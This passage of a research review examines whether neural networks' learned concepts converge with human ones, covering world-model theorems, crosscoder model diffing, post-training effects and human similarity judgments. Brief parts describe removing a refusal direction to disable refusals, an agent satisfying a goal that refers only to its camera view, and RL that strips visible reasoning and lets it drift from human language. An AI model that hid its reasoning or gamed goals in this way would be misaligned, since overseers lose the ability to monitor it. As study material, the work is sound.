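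In the permutation experiments, Meng and colleagues fitted linear probes for properties the network had not been trained on. The average $R^2$ was 0.21 after training on one property, 0.31 after eight and 0.30 after sixteen, compared with 0.215 for an untrained network. In a parallel experiment with integers, the average for transformers rose from 0.20 with one task to 0.37 with sixteen. Training on more tasks made other properties somewhat easier to decode, but linear probes still left most of the variation unexplained.

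### Agents with many goals

An agent that pursues goals over many steps has to anticipate the results of its actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a sufficiently varied set of such goals, one can reconstruct a predictive model of its environment from its choices. The result holds for any architecture and training method.

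The proof uses either-or goals, which the agent can meet in one of two ways. Suppose a delivery robot slips on 30% of its crossings of an icy bridge. It can turn left first and succeed if it then slips at most $k$ times in ten crossings, or turn right first and succeed if it then slips more than $k$ times. With $k = 2$, turning right is better, because the chance of at most two slips is 38%. With $k = 3$, turning left is better, because the chance of at most three is 65%. If the robot switches from right to left as $k$ rises from 2 to 3, an observer can infer that it slips about 30% of the time, even if no part of the robot outputs that number.

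Let $n$ be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and let $\delta$ be the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. Richens and colleagues show that an observer can estimate any transition probability $P$ in the environment with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error for the icy bridge is at most about 0.07. If the robot injures a pedestrian 1% of the times it speeds through a crossing, the error is at most about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The theorem therefore allows an agent this capable to act as if such injuries never happened. Imperfect agents need not learn rare transitions, as Richens and colleagues point out, and many serious harms are rare.

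They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their method recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. This seems to imply that an agent must model things it can never see, because the goals refer to the true state of the world. If the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without modeling the world behind them. For example, if a robot's goal is that its camera never shows an injured person, it may not need to model injuries outside the camera's view.

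The theorem thus supports the multitask argument but has a similar gap. The goals in the proof are defined using the particular states whose probabilities the observer wants to know, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent must represent distinctions that don't matter for any of its goals. Richens and colleagues also note that they prove only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

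### Adding new cases and new tasks

Convergence on familiar cases doesn't ensure that a network will treat new ones consistently. Park tested this by adding 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic. Park started with a model that had learned all seven tasks and whose main directions of variation resembled a world map, then trained it on 100,000 examples of a single task involving Atlantis, mixed with some of the original data so that it wouldn't forget the real cities. If the model had one common map, learning where Atlantis is through any one task should have been enough for it to handle Atlantis in the others.

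After learning Atlantis through angles, the model improved substantially on every type of Atlantis question, but after learning it through distances, it could answer only distance questions about it. The CKA between models trained on one task each partly predicted how much other tasks improved, even though the model in this experiment had learned all seven together. Park calls tasks with a low CKA to the others *divergent*, and distance was the clear example.

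Park also tried all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to do about as well as the better of its two tasks alone. The pairs that clearly fell short all included distance. Adding distance examples therefore hurt performance, although they were correct and consistent with the rest of the data. A linear probe fitted on real cities located Atlantis with errors nearly ten times as large when distance was one of the two tasks. When Park included Atlantis from the start of training, the probe located it as accurately as any other city, so its position in the ocean wasn't the problem. The harm persisted in a model with about four times as many parameters.

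Park suggests that further training on distances stored Atlantis in parts of the representation that the other tasks don't use. This is a hypothesis, as the experiment didn't identify a mechanism. The link between low similarity and poor integration also depends heavily on one task in one small world. Still, the experiment shows that learning about new cases can be inconsistent even when similarity among existing ones is high. If a hospital's network learned about a new kind of injury only from insurance claims, it might predict the cost correctly but fail to recognize the condition as an injury in triage.

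Learning a new task about familiar things also depends on earlier training. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) trained networks on single rules before testing them on tasks that combined three. This training made the representations of the rules more consistent across tasks, but raised accuracy on the combined tasks only from 23% to 32%, where chance was 25%.

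Meng and colleagues found that training on a closely related task matters more than the number of tasks. They gave transformers 20 examples of a new task, subtracting one from a number. Models first trained on eight tasks, including adding one, reached 72% accuracy. Models trained without adding one reached 17%, although removing that task also changed how much training the models got on the other seven. Models trained on sixteen tasks, including adding one, reached 21%, and doubling their initial training raised this to 36%. On other new tasks, the eight-task models did much worse, reaching 8% on addition with remainders and 0% on sorting.

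## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to learned concepts

A language model's training objective changes partway through training. Developers first train a *base model* to predict the next word in a large collection of text. They then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, which usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, where the model learns to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning often follows, rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program confirms are correct, such as the solution to a mathematics problem.

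Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a base model trained on millions of hospital notes, rewarding it for estimating payments correctly. The model probably begins with a concept of injury that includes bruises that heal without treatment. The new reward might narrow that concept to exclude such bruises, or it might leave the concept intact and change only how the model uses it. In the second case, a monitor could still read the concept from the model's internal activity, even if the model's answers no longer depended on it.

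### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A post-trained model has the same architecture as its base model and starts from the same weights, so each neuron has an exact counterpart and a probe fitted on one version can run unchanged on the other. Researchers can use similarity scores to see which layers changed. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to score answers by preference mostly changed the middle and final layers.

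Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether probes transfer between the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the base model simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in, and took the difference between the average representations of the two kinds. A probe can use this difference as a direction for classifying new statements. On six sets of statements, the base model's probe classified the post-trained model's representations about as well as the post-trained model's own probe did, with differences from 2.3 percentage points worse to 3.8 points better. Adding the base model's direction to the post-trained model's activations also flipped its answers between "true" and "false" about as effectively as adding its own direction. Together, these results are evidence that the two models share a direction that probes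 can read and that affects their answers, though only for short, unambiguous facts.

Refusal gave a different result. The researchers computed a refusal direction for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Removing the post-trained model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Adding its own direction made the post-trained model refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

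The experiment tested whether a direction controls refusal, which is an action, and the base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests to begin with. It did not test whether a probe for harmful requests still works, so it does not show that the concept of harm changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) comes closer to testing whether probes still work. It reports that probes fitted on base models keep working on versions trained to imitate another model, although the representations have rotated.

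Du, Li and colleagues also copied internal states between the base and post-trained models, which is like stitching without a translator. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had apparently kept the old representations of facts usable while adding new ones that the base model couldn't use.

The effect of post-training also depends on the position in the text where it is measured. *Represented but misread* (2026) used probes for a text's authorship and found that post-training changed them little at the words of the text itself. At the position where the model forms its answer, post-training reorganized the authorship information and, in four of six model families, made it harder to decode for at least one collection of texts. A model can therefore represent a property of a text and still answer a question about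 that property badly.

### Crosscoders

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs no labels, unlike a probe. It extends the *sparse autoencoder*, which describes a model's activity as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction that ideally has a single meaning, such as "mentions a burn".

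A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. For input $x$, feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j(x)$, but a separate direction in each model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstructed activity and $b$ is a constant. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to

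$$\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

which keeps the description short. If the burn feature has a long direction in both models, they share it. If its direction in the base model shrinks to nothing, the feature appears to be new.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features belonged only to the base model and a similar number only to the fine-tuned model, so about 99% were shared. Almost all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand did not. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way.

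In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues couldn't immediately interpret most of the features that belonged to only one model. They found that such features tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues avoid separate groups of features. They train a dictionary on the model before fine-tuning, then fine-tune the dictionary too and observe how its features change.

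### Features wrongly counted as new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the penalty itself produces many of the apparently new features. Suppose that the burn feature contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activity and 0.35 units to the base model's, and that the penalty is 0.8 per unit. For the base model, the crosscoder chooses the length $d$ that minimizes

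$$(0.35-d)^2 + 0.8\,d$$

Any length above zero increases the penalty more than it reduces the error, so the best choice is $d=0$. For the chat model, the same calculation with 1 in place of 0.35 gives $d=0.6$. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at about a third of the strength.

The penalty also does not discourage duplicates. One shared feature for burns receives the same penalty as two separate ones, one for each model, because the penalty adds the two lengths. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one per model, that pointed in the same direction.

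To detect both errors, they found the multiple of the chat model's direction that best explains the base model's activity, then divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. The ratio is near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for one equally present in both models. In the burn example it is 0.35. They also trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text instead of penalizing length.

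The standard crosscoder, applied to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model. Most of these failed more detailed versions of this test, while most of the exclusive features from the revised crosscoder passed. The revised crosscoder's exclusive features included ones for harmful requests, stereotypes, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own emotions. About 40% of them responded mainly to the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

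These features affected the model's output. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features from the revised crosscoder that were most specific to the chat model, added some of them to the base model's activity, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Over the first nine word fragments of an answer, adding the more specific half reduced the difference from the chat model's predictions by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%.

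Some of these features come close to the concepts of harm and honesty, so it is important to know whether post-training created them. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new places. For example, a base model trained on text about bombs may already represent bomb-making instructions, and chat training may only have made that concept active at the end of a user's request.

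### Supervised fine-tuning moves representations further

Supervised fine-tuning still trains a model to predict the next word, but on different text. Reinforcement learning replaces that objective with maximizing reward. Several studies have found that reinforcement learning changes representations less than supervised fine-tuning does, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the type of objective mattered most.

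Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on the same prompts, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning. They then chose versions with similar accuracy on the new task and compared each version's representations of unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs with the original model's. Similarity to the original, measured by a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of close neighbors, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers and had no penalty for moving away from the original model.

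In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model only on mathematics and measured how far its average representation moved along two main directions of variation. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model supplied the example answers, with or without its extended "thinking". The table also includes the developer's own post-trained version.

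| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| Supervised, with thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Supervised, without thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| Developer's version | 40.4 | 13.9 | 129.8 |

Reinforcement learning moved the model least in every column, but on non-reasoning tasks it was nearly tied with one of the supervised versions. Two directions are also a coarse summary of a large model.

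*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a crosscoder to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, each applied to the same two Qwen models on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning soon produced many features that the base model seemed to lack and suppressed many that it had, while reinforcement learning did little of either. The crosscoder used the type of penalty that Minder and colleagues criticize, so the counts of new features are probably too high. The contrast between the methods is more trustworthy because the same flaw affects both.

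Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. In reinforcement learning, the model produces them itself. Let $p(y)$ be the original probability of answer $y$, and $p(S)$ the total probability of all correct answers. Of all the ways to be correct every time, the one closest to the original model keeps the correct answers in their original proportions:

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(S)} \quad \text{for correct } y$$

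"Closest" here refers to Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in its usual wording 60% of the time, a correct answer in another wording 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The closest solution that is always correct uses the usual wording 86% of the time and the other wording 14% of the time, at a divergence of 0.36 from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use the second wording pushes that wording toward 100%, where the divergence is 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning reaches the closest solution under conditions that neural networks only partly meet.

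They tested this explanation with a small network trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even by outputting any digit of the same parity. When they chose the labels for supervised fine-tuning to stay as close as possible to the network's original answers, it forgot even less of an earlier task than it did under reinforcement learning. Another network, fine-tuned on the answers of a network trained with reinforcement learning, forgot no more than the network that supplied the answers. In this experiment, forgetting depended on the distribution of answers the network learned, not on the algorithm or the form of the objective. This result fits Kulveit's emphasis on shared conditions better than the view that the objective alone determines the concepts.

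### Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and tools

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed one dictionary of features through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. They mainly studied a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. The largest change in a feature's average activity was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27. Most of the features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the symbols that mark formulas. Those that grew weaker responded to the objects and units in a problem, or to connecting text.

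This change looks smaller by some measures than by others. Only about ten features changed substantially, but the overlap between the active features and the base model's fell to 72%.

The reward required both a correct number and a particular answer format. When Du, Tang and colleagues added the strengthened features to the original model without training it, the share of answers that met both conditions rose from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Ignoring format, 27.5% of answers were correct in the original model, 33% with the added features and 31% after training. Short training had therefore mostly taught the model to present answers it could already find. For a related mathematics model, they examined 29 problems where its single most likely answer was correct only after training. The base model had solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts.

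After another 2,000 training steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30% to 41%. The researchers also found a group of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic, but forcing them on in the base model recovered only a small part of the improvement. Some of what the model learned seems to be a process it sustains while writing, which adding fixed directions can't reproduce. Du, Tang and colleagues designed a test of whether reinforcement learning can create entirely new features, but report no result from it.

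*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through 2,400 steps of training on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from its context fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of a probe for the same information showed no trend. The model seems to have become worse at using information it still represented. But the probe was refitted at each stage, so the information could have moved to a different direction. In an Olmo 2 model, the largest change came earlier, when supervised fine-tuning raised probe accuracy from 79% to 95%. Preference training and reinforcement learning then added little.

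*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traces a model's use of software tools, learned through reinforcement learning, to one feature. So a new behavior may require little change to the rest of the representation.

### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, post-training leaves the concepts that a model learned from text mostly intact. The transfer of truthfulness probes supports this, as do the large share of common features in Claude 3 Sonnet and the similarity of 0.94 after reinforcement learning. If so, the insurer's model would keep its original concept of injury, and the reward would mainly affect when that concept influences an answer.

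On the other reading, these runs were too short or stayed too close to human data to show what heavy optimization would do. For example, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* included a preliminary run on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that had received only reinforcement learning. Their representations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models' representations, and the safety probe worked almost exactly as it had on the base models. The researchers left these models out of the main study because a model that has barely changed can't show whether a probe survives change. Huan and colleagues' comparison also suggests that laboratory experiments understate the effect of full post-training, since the developer's version had changed more than any of theirs.

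The mathematics of Shenfeld and colleagues implies that reinforcement learning has to move a model further when the original model succeeds less often. The divergence of the closest solution from the original model is $-\ln p(S)$, where $p(S)$ is the original model's success rate. This divergence is 0.36 at a success rate of 70% and 13.8 at one in a million. Mathematics problems that a base model solves within 64 attempts are near the easy end of this range. An agent that learns, over many stages, to do things that almost never occur in human text would be near the other end. The stability of concepts in the easy cases is therefore weak evidence about the hard ones, although a large change in outputs need not require an equally large change in concepts.

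*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning with checkable answers sets no limit on how far a model's written reasoning can drift from human language. Only the final answer earns reward, so any reasoning that leads to the correct answer is rewarded equally. Supervised fine-tuning does limit drift, because its examples come from a fixed set. The theorem is compatible with the finding that reinforcement learning changes models less than supervised fine-tuning does, because the theorem concerns what the objective permits, while the experiments measured what happened in limited runs that began with a model of human text.

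In one of Du, Tang and colleagues' heavier training runs, the model learned to give only the answer on its training problems, shortening its responses from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. On other problems, it still wrote solutions of normal length, and the features it needed for arithmetic remained active. Training had removed the visible reasoning only where the model didn't need it. This supports the first reading for this model, but it also shows how readily optimization removes whatever doesn't increase the reward.

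None of these studies tested whether a value-relevant concept still covers the same borderline cases after long reinforcement learning. A probe for injury could stay accurate on fractures and burns while the model changed how it classifies untreated bruises. Cases that first appear during reinforcement learning are a separate risk, because a model may learn about them in a form that its older concepts don't cover, as with Park's added cities.

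## How closely learned concepts match human ones

The triage network and the insurer's network could agree completely about which photographs show injuries and still disagree with the hospital's nurses. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar pattern in object recognition, where people tended to make errors on different pictures from those that both contrastive networks and classifiers got wrong. On very noisy pictures, people also spread their wrong answers fairly evenly over the categories, whereas the networks favored one category.

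### The odd-one-out task

Errors show where people and networks disagree about a label. To compare how people and networks organize objects, researchers use a task from psychology in which a person picks which of three pictures differs most from the other two. The choice implies that the other two are the most alike. The task avoids rating scales, which different people might use differently.

Most of these studies use THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million choices by 5,301 people, and later studies have used 4.7 million.

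A network's answer comes from its representation. For each pair of pictures, the researchers compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\mathsf T}x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

They keep the most similar pair together, and the third picture is the odd one out. The two invented models that represent each photograph by a single number can illustrate this, using distance instead of cosine. In model A, the burned arm is 2 units from the cracked cup and 9 from the family picnic, so the picnic is the odd one out. In model B, these distances are reversed, so the cup is the odd one out.

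Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, on which the network picks the same odd one out as a person. Guessing gives 33%. The maximum is well below 100% because people disagree about triplets with no obvious answer, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. The dataset's creators collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated that no model could exceed about 67%.

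### What predicts a closer match

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues tested whether a network's objective, training data, architecture or size predicts how well it matches people. Networks with the same architecture but different objectives differed substantially in how well they matched people. Networks with the same objective but different architectures matched people about equally well, although some were much better than others at classifying ImageNet photographs. Across all the models, ImageNet accuracy was almost unrelated to the human match (a correlation of 0.099), and the number of parameters didn't predict it either. Two smaller datasets, in which people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity, showed the same pattern.

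Even small differences between objectives seemed to matter. Two contrastive methods matched people better than three methods that pull altered copies of a picture together without pushing other pictures away. Those three were better at ImageNet classification.

The training data mattered too. Image-text models and a classifier trained on a very large collection matched people best after a linear adjustment. But the effect of data is harder to isolate, because the image-text models differ from the others in both objective and data, as they do in Ciernik and colleagues' comparison of 64 models. More data of the same kind didn't clearly help, since models trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures gave similar results.

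No kind of training was best for every concept. Without the adjustment, image-text models were among the worst on triplets that depend on vehicles but much better than most other models on sports equipment.

These results count against the idea that networks approach human concepts simply by getting larger or better at their task. However, most models in the size and accuracy comparisons were ImageNet classifiers, and defenders of convergence expect such narrow training to produce differences.

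### Matching objects without their names

A network can do well on the odd-one-out task without arranging similar objects the way people do. Takahashi and colleagues tested for this by hiding the objects' names and trying to match human and network representations using only the distances between objects.

Suppose that people's judgments put a dog 1 unit from a wolf and 5 from a car, with the wolf 4 from the car. A network has three unnamed objects, P, Q and R, with distances of 4 between P and Q, 1 between Q and R, and 5 between P and R. Only one assignment fits, in which P is the car, Q the wolf and R the dog. For 1,854 objects, an algorithm searches for the matching $\Gamma$ that minimizes

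$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\Gamma_{ik}\Gamma_{jl}$$

where $D$ and $D'$ are the distances in the human and network representations, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is how strongly the algorithm matches human object $i$ with network object $k$. Takahashi and colleagues then checked how often it had matched an object with itself, or at least with something in the same category.

| Training | RSA with people | Same object, best models | Same category, best models |
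|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text matching (CLIP) | About 0.5 | About 20% | About 50% |
| Classification | About 0.4 | About 10% | Over 40% |
| Contrastive, then classification | About 0.45 | About 10% | Over 40% |
| Contrastive only | About 0.4 | Chance | Chance (about 15%) |

The RSA scores are nearly the same across objectives, but the matching rates differ greatly. Random matching would get about 0.05% of objects right. The most useful comparison is between the last two rows, because some of these networks had the same architecture and learned from the same ImageNet photographs. Adding training on labels raised their object matches from chance to about 10%. This is good evidence that the objective, together with the labels it requires, affects how closely a network's fine structure matches people's.

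The contrastive networks partly resembled people. When Takahashi and colleagues grouped each network's representations into clusters, the contrastive networks' clusters fit human categories about as well as the classifiers' did. So training without labels can produce broad groups such as animals and vehicles while arranging individual objects differently.

The search can also get stuck on a poor solution, and many networks trained with labels or captions scored at chance in the main analysis. When the researchers instead chose the solution with the most correct matches, most of these networks reached about 10%, but no network trained without labels or captions exceeded 1.5%. This selection uses the correct answers, but it gave both groups the same advantage.

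### Training networks toward human judgments

If the objective causes part of the mismatch, a different objective should reduce it. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* by training networks to reproduce human similarity judgments.

Human judgments are expensive, so they first made a *teacher* that could imitate them. They took an image-text model and fitted a linear adjustment to the THINGS choices. The teacher assigns each pair $\{a,b\}$ in a triplet $\{i,j,k\}$ a probability of being the most similar:

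$$p(\{a,b\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

For example, similarities of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The researchers fitted these probabilities to estimates of how divided people were, so the teacher learned which triplets are ambiguous as well as which answer is most common. It correctly predicted 61.7% of new THINGS choices.

The teacher then labeled 10 million triplets of ImageNet photographs, and the researchers trained several other networks to give the same probabilities. They tested these networks against new human judgments at three levels of detail, which came from 473 people, according to the study's 2024 preprint.

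| Type of judgment | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At category boundaries | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The last column shows how often one person's answer matched the majority answer of the others. A network can score higher than this because it is scored against the majority answer, and a good model of the average person disagrees with the majority less often than many individuals do.

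Ordinary objectives leave out how broad categories relate to each other, as the first column shows. One standard classifier scored 36% on broadly different things, barely better than guessing, while another scored 94% at category boundaries. Classification rewards a network for separating lizards from plants but not for placing lizards closer to fish than to fruit. In one classifier, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colors, textures or backgrounds. After the new training, they moved closer to other animals.

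These results don't fully agree with those of Takahashi and colleagues, who found the largest differences between objectives at the level of single objects. Here, the self-supervised DINOv1 was the best network on judgments within a category before the new training. But Takahashi and colleagues didn't test DINOv1, and their test, finding one object's counterpart among 1,854, is much stricter than choosing among three.

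Networks with different objectives had dissimilar representations at first, but much more similar ones after they all learned from the same teacher. This supports the view that shared training conditions produce convergence. It doesn't show that the networks would have reached the human arrangement without human judgments.

But the human arrangement also helped with other tasks. When a classifier had only one labeled example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them. These gains are some evidence that human categories reflect real regularities, because they would be surprising if the categories were arbitrary.

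### Comparisons with the brain

Evidence from brain recordings is mixed on whether the objective matters. Takahashi and colleagues cite a large 2024 comparison by Conwell and colleagues, which found that networks with different objectives were about equally similar to human visual representations. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared networks with different tasks, architectures and training data, and found that the dimensions they shared were the most similar to brain activity. Reducing a network to fewer than 10 of these dimensions barely changed its similarity to the brain.

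*A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* provides a more direct test by comparing a standard ImageNet network with versions fine-tuned toward a bias for animals or for objects. In the front part of a brain region that helps recognize objects, the correlation with brain activity was 0.18 for the animal-biased network, 0.11 for the object-biased one and 0.08 for the standard one. In the back part, the animal-biased network had no such advantage over the object-biased one.

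These findings are compatible if a few broad dimensions account for most of the similarity and the objective affects the rest. *Representation Biases* warns that networks represent some features much more strongly than others, depending on factors such as how simple or common they are, and that this can distort comparisons with brains. A network can therefore match brain activity well, or have a high CKA, and still lack a narrow concept such as injury.

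### Language models and multimodal models

Language models learn from text in which people describe and classify things, so one might expect them to match human concepts more closely. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested two early models on the odd-one-out task. GPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures, and each made about 4.7 million choices.

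For each model, the researchers looked for a short list of nonnegative numbers per object that would predict these choices. They kept 66 dimensions, to match the number found in human data. Many had an obvious meaning, such as food, animals or vehicles, although neither model had been trained to produce them. A simple classifier sorted objects into 18 human categories with 83% accuracy using GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78% using Gemini's and 87% using those from human data. Chance was about 10%.

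The lists also differed. Only the human data had separate dimensions for white, red, black and several shapes, while the models had narrower ones for vegetables, headwear and livestock. The human data may lack a vegetable dimension only because people group vegetables with other food when they judge similarity. People can still recognize vegetables, so the missing dimension doesn't show that they lack the concept.

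How closely a model matches humans also depends on how researchers obtain its answers. Du, Fu and colleagues compared asking a model for its choice with computing the choice from its vectors. For the multimodal model Qwen2-VL, similarities based on its stated choices correlated with human ones at 0.70, and those based on its vectors at 0.42. For the language model Llama 3.1, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. A model can therefore give human-like answers even when the distances between its vectors are less human-like.

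In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) measured vectors directly in more than 40 language models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. When they clustered each model's vectors, the overlap with human categories averaged about 0.55 at the best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

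The models did much worse on *typicality*, which is how good an example of its category an item is. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The researchers compared such ratings with the cosine similarity between each item's vector and its category's vector. For most models trained on next-token prediction, the correlation was below 0.15. BERT, a much smaller model that learns by filling in missing words, reached 0.38. The layers that separated categories best were generally worse at typicality.

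Shani and colleagues suggest that BERT differs from the larger models because of its training objective. This is plausible, but the models also differ in architecture, size and data. The low correlations may also partly reflect the method, since most of them come from the input layer, where a word has the same vector in every context. A model might still rank birds correctly by typicality when asked, just as Qwen2-VL's choices were more human-like than its vectors.

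The same study argues that language models compress information more efficiently than people do but lose nuance. It scores a set of clusters by adding the number of bits needed to record each item's cluster to the average squared distance between items and their cluster's center. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters scored lower than human categories. But the clustering method looks for groups with small distances to their centers, which gives it an advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes. The typicality result is better evidence of a real difference between models and people.

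Some of the mismatch may come from what text leaves out. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared about 4,400 word concepts in people and models. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), a preprint of this work, reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people well on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but less well on sensory and motor features. GPT-4 matched people better than GPT-3.5 did, and this improvement was associated with its additional training on images.

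### Missing concepts or different weights

A network may disagree with people because it lacks a concept or because it gives the concept a different weight. Suppose that a network records two features of each photograph, damage and the presence of people. The burned arm has both, the cracked cup only damage, and the picnic only people. If the network multiplies damage by $a$ and people by $b$, the inner products are

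$$S_{\text{arm,cup}} = a^2, \qquad S_{\text{arm,picnic}} = b^2, \qquad S_{\text{cup,picnic}} = 0$$

The cup is the odd one out when $a=1$ and $b=2$, but the picnic is when $a=2$ and $b=1$. Both networks have both concepts, and changing the weights is enough to make them agree.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, found that people and an image classifier differed greatly in how much weight they gave to appearance and meaning. They derived 68 dimensions from human choices and 70 from the classifier's, and asked raters whether each was mainly about appearance or meaning. The human dimensions were mainly about meaning, while the classifier's were mainly about appearance or a mixture of the two. CLIP also relied more on appearance than people did, but the difference was smaller.

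To find out how much changing the weights can improve the match with human choices, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues multiplied each network's vectors by a matrix $W$ fitted to those choices, and tested the results on objects they hadn't used for fitting. Accuracy rose to 60–61.5% for the image-text models and the classifier trained on the largest collection, roughly 80% of the way from guessing to the estimated maximum. A model fitted directly to human choices, without a network, reached about 64%, but works only for objects in its training data. The same matrices also improved the match with human judgments in the two smaller datasets.

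The adjustment also reduced the differences between networks trained with different objectives. The objective therefore partly affects how strongly a network represents a feature, rather than whether it represents it. However, $W$ can also combine many weak signals into one strong one, as a probe does, so its success is evidence that the information can be read out of the network, but not that the network uses it.

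Fitting a network to human similarity judgments can make it perform worse on other tasks. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reports this trade-off. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found almost no trade-off with their later method, which also discourages large changes to the original representation.

Some of the mismatch remains after any such adjustment. For most networks, a linear regression explained over 70% of the variation in the human dimensions that matter most for similarity judgments, but less in the minor ones. Sports and royalty were among the harder concepts to recover. An object is royal mostly because of social facts that may not be visible in a photograph.

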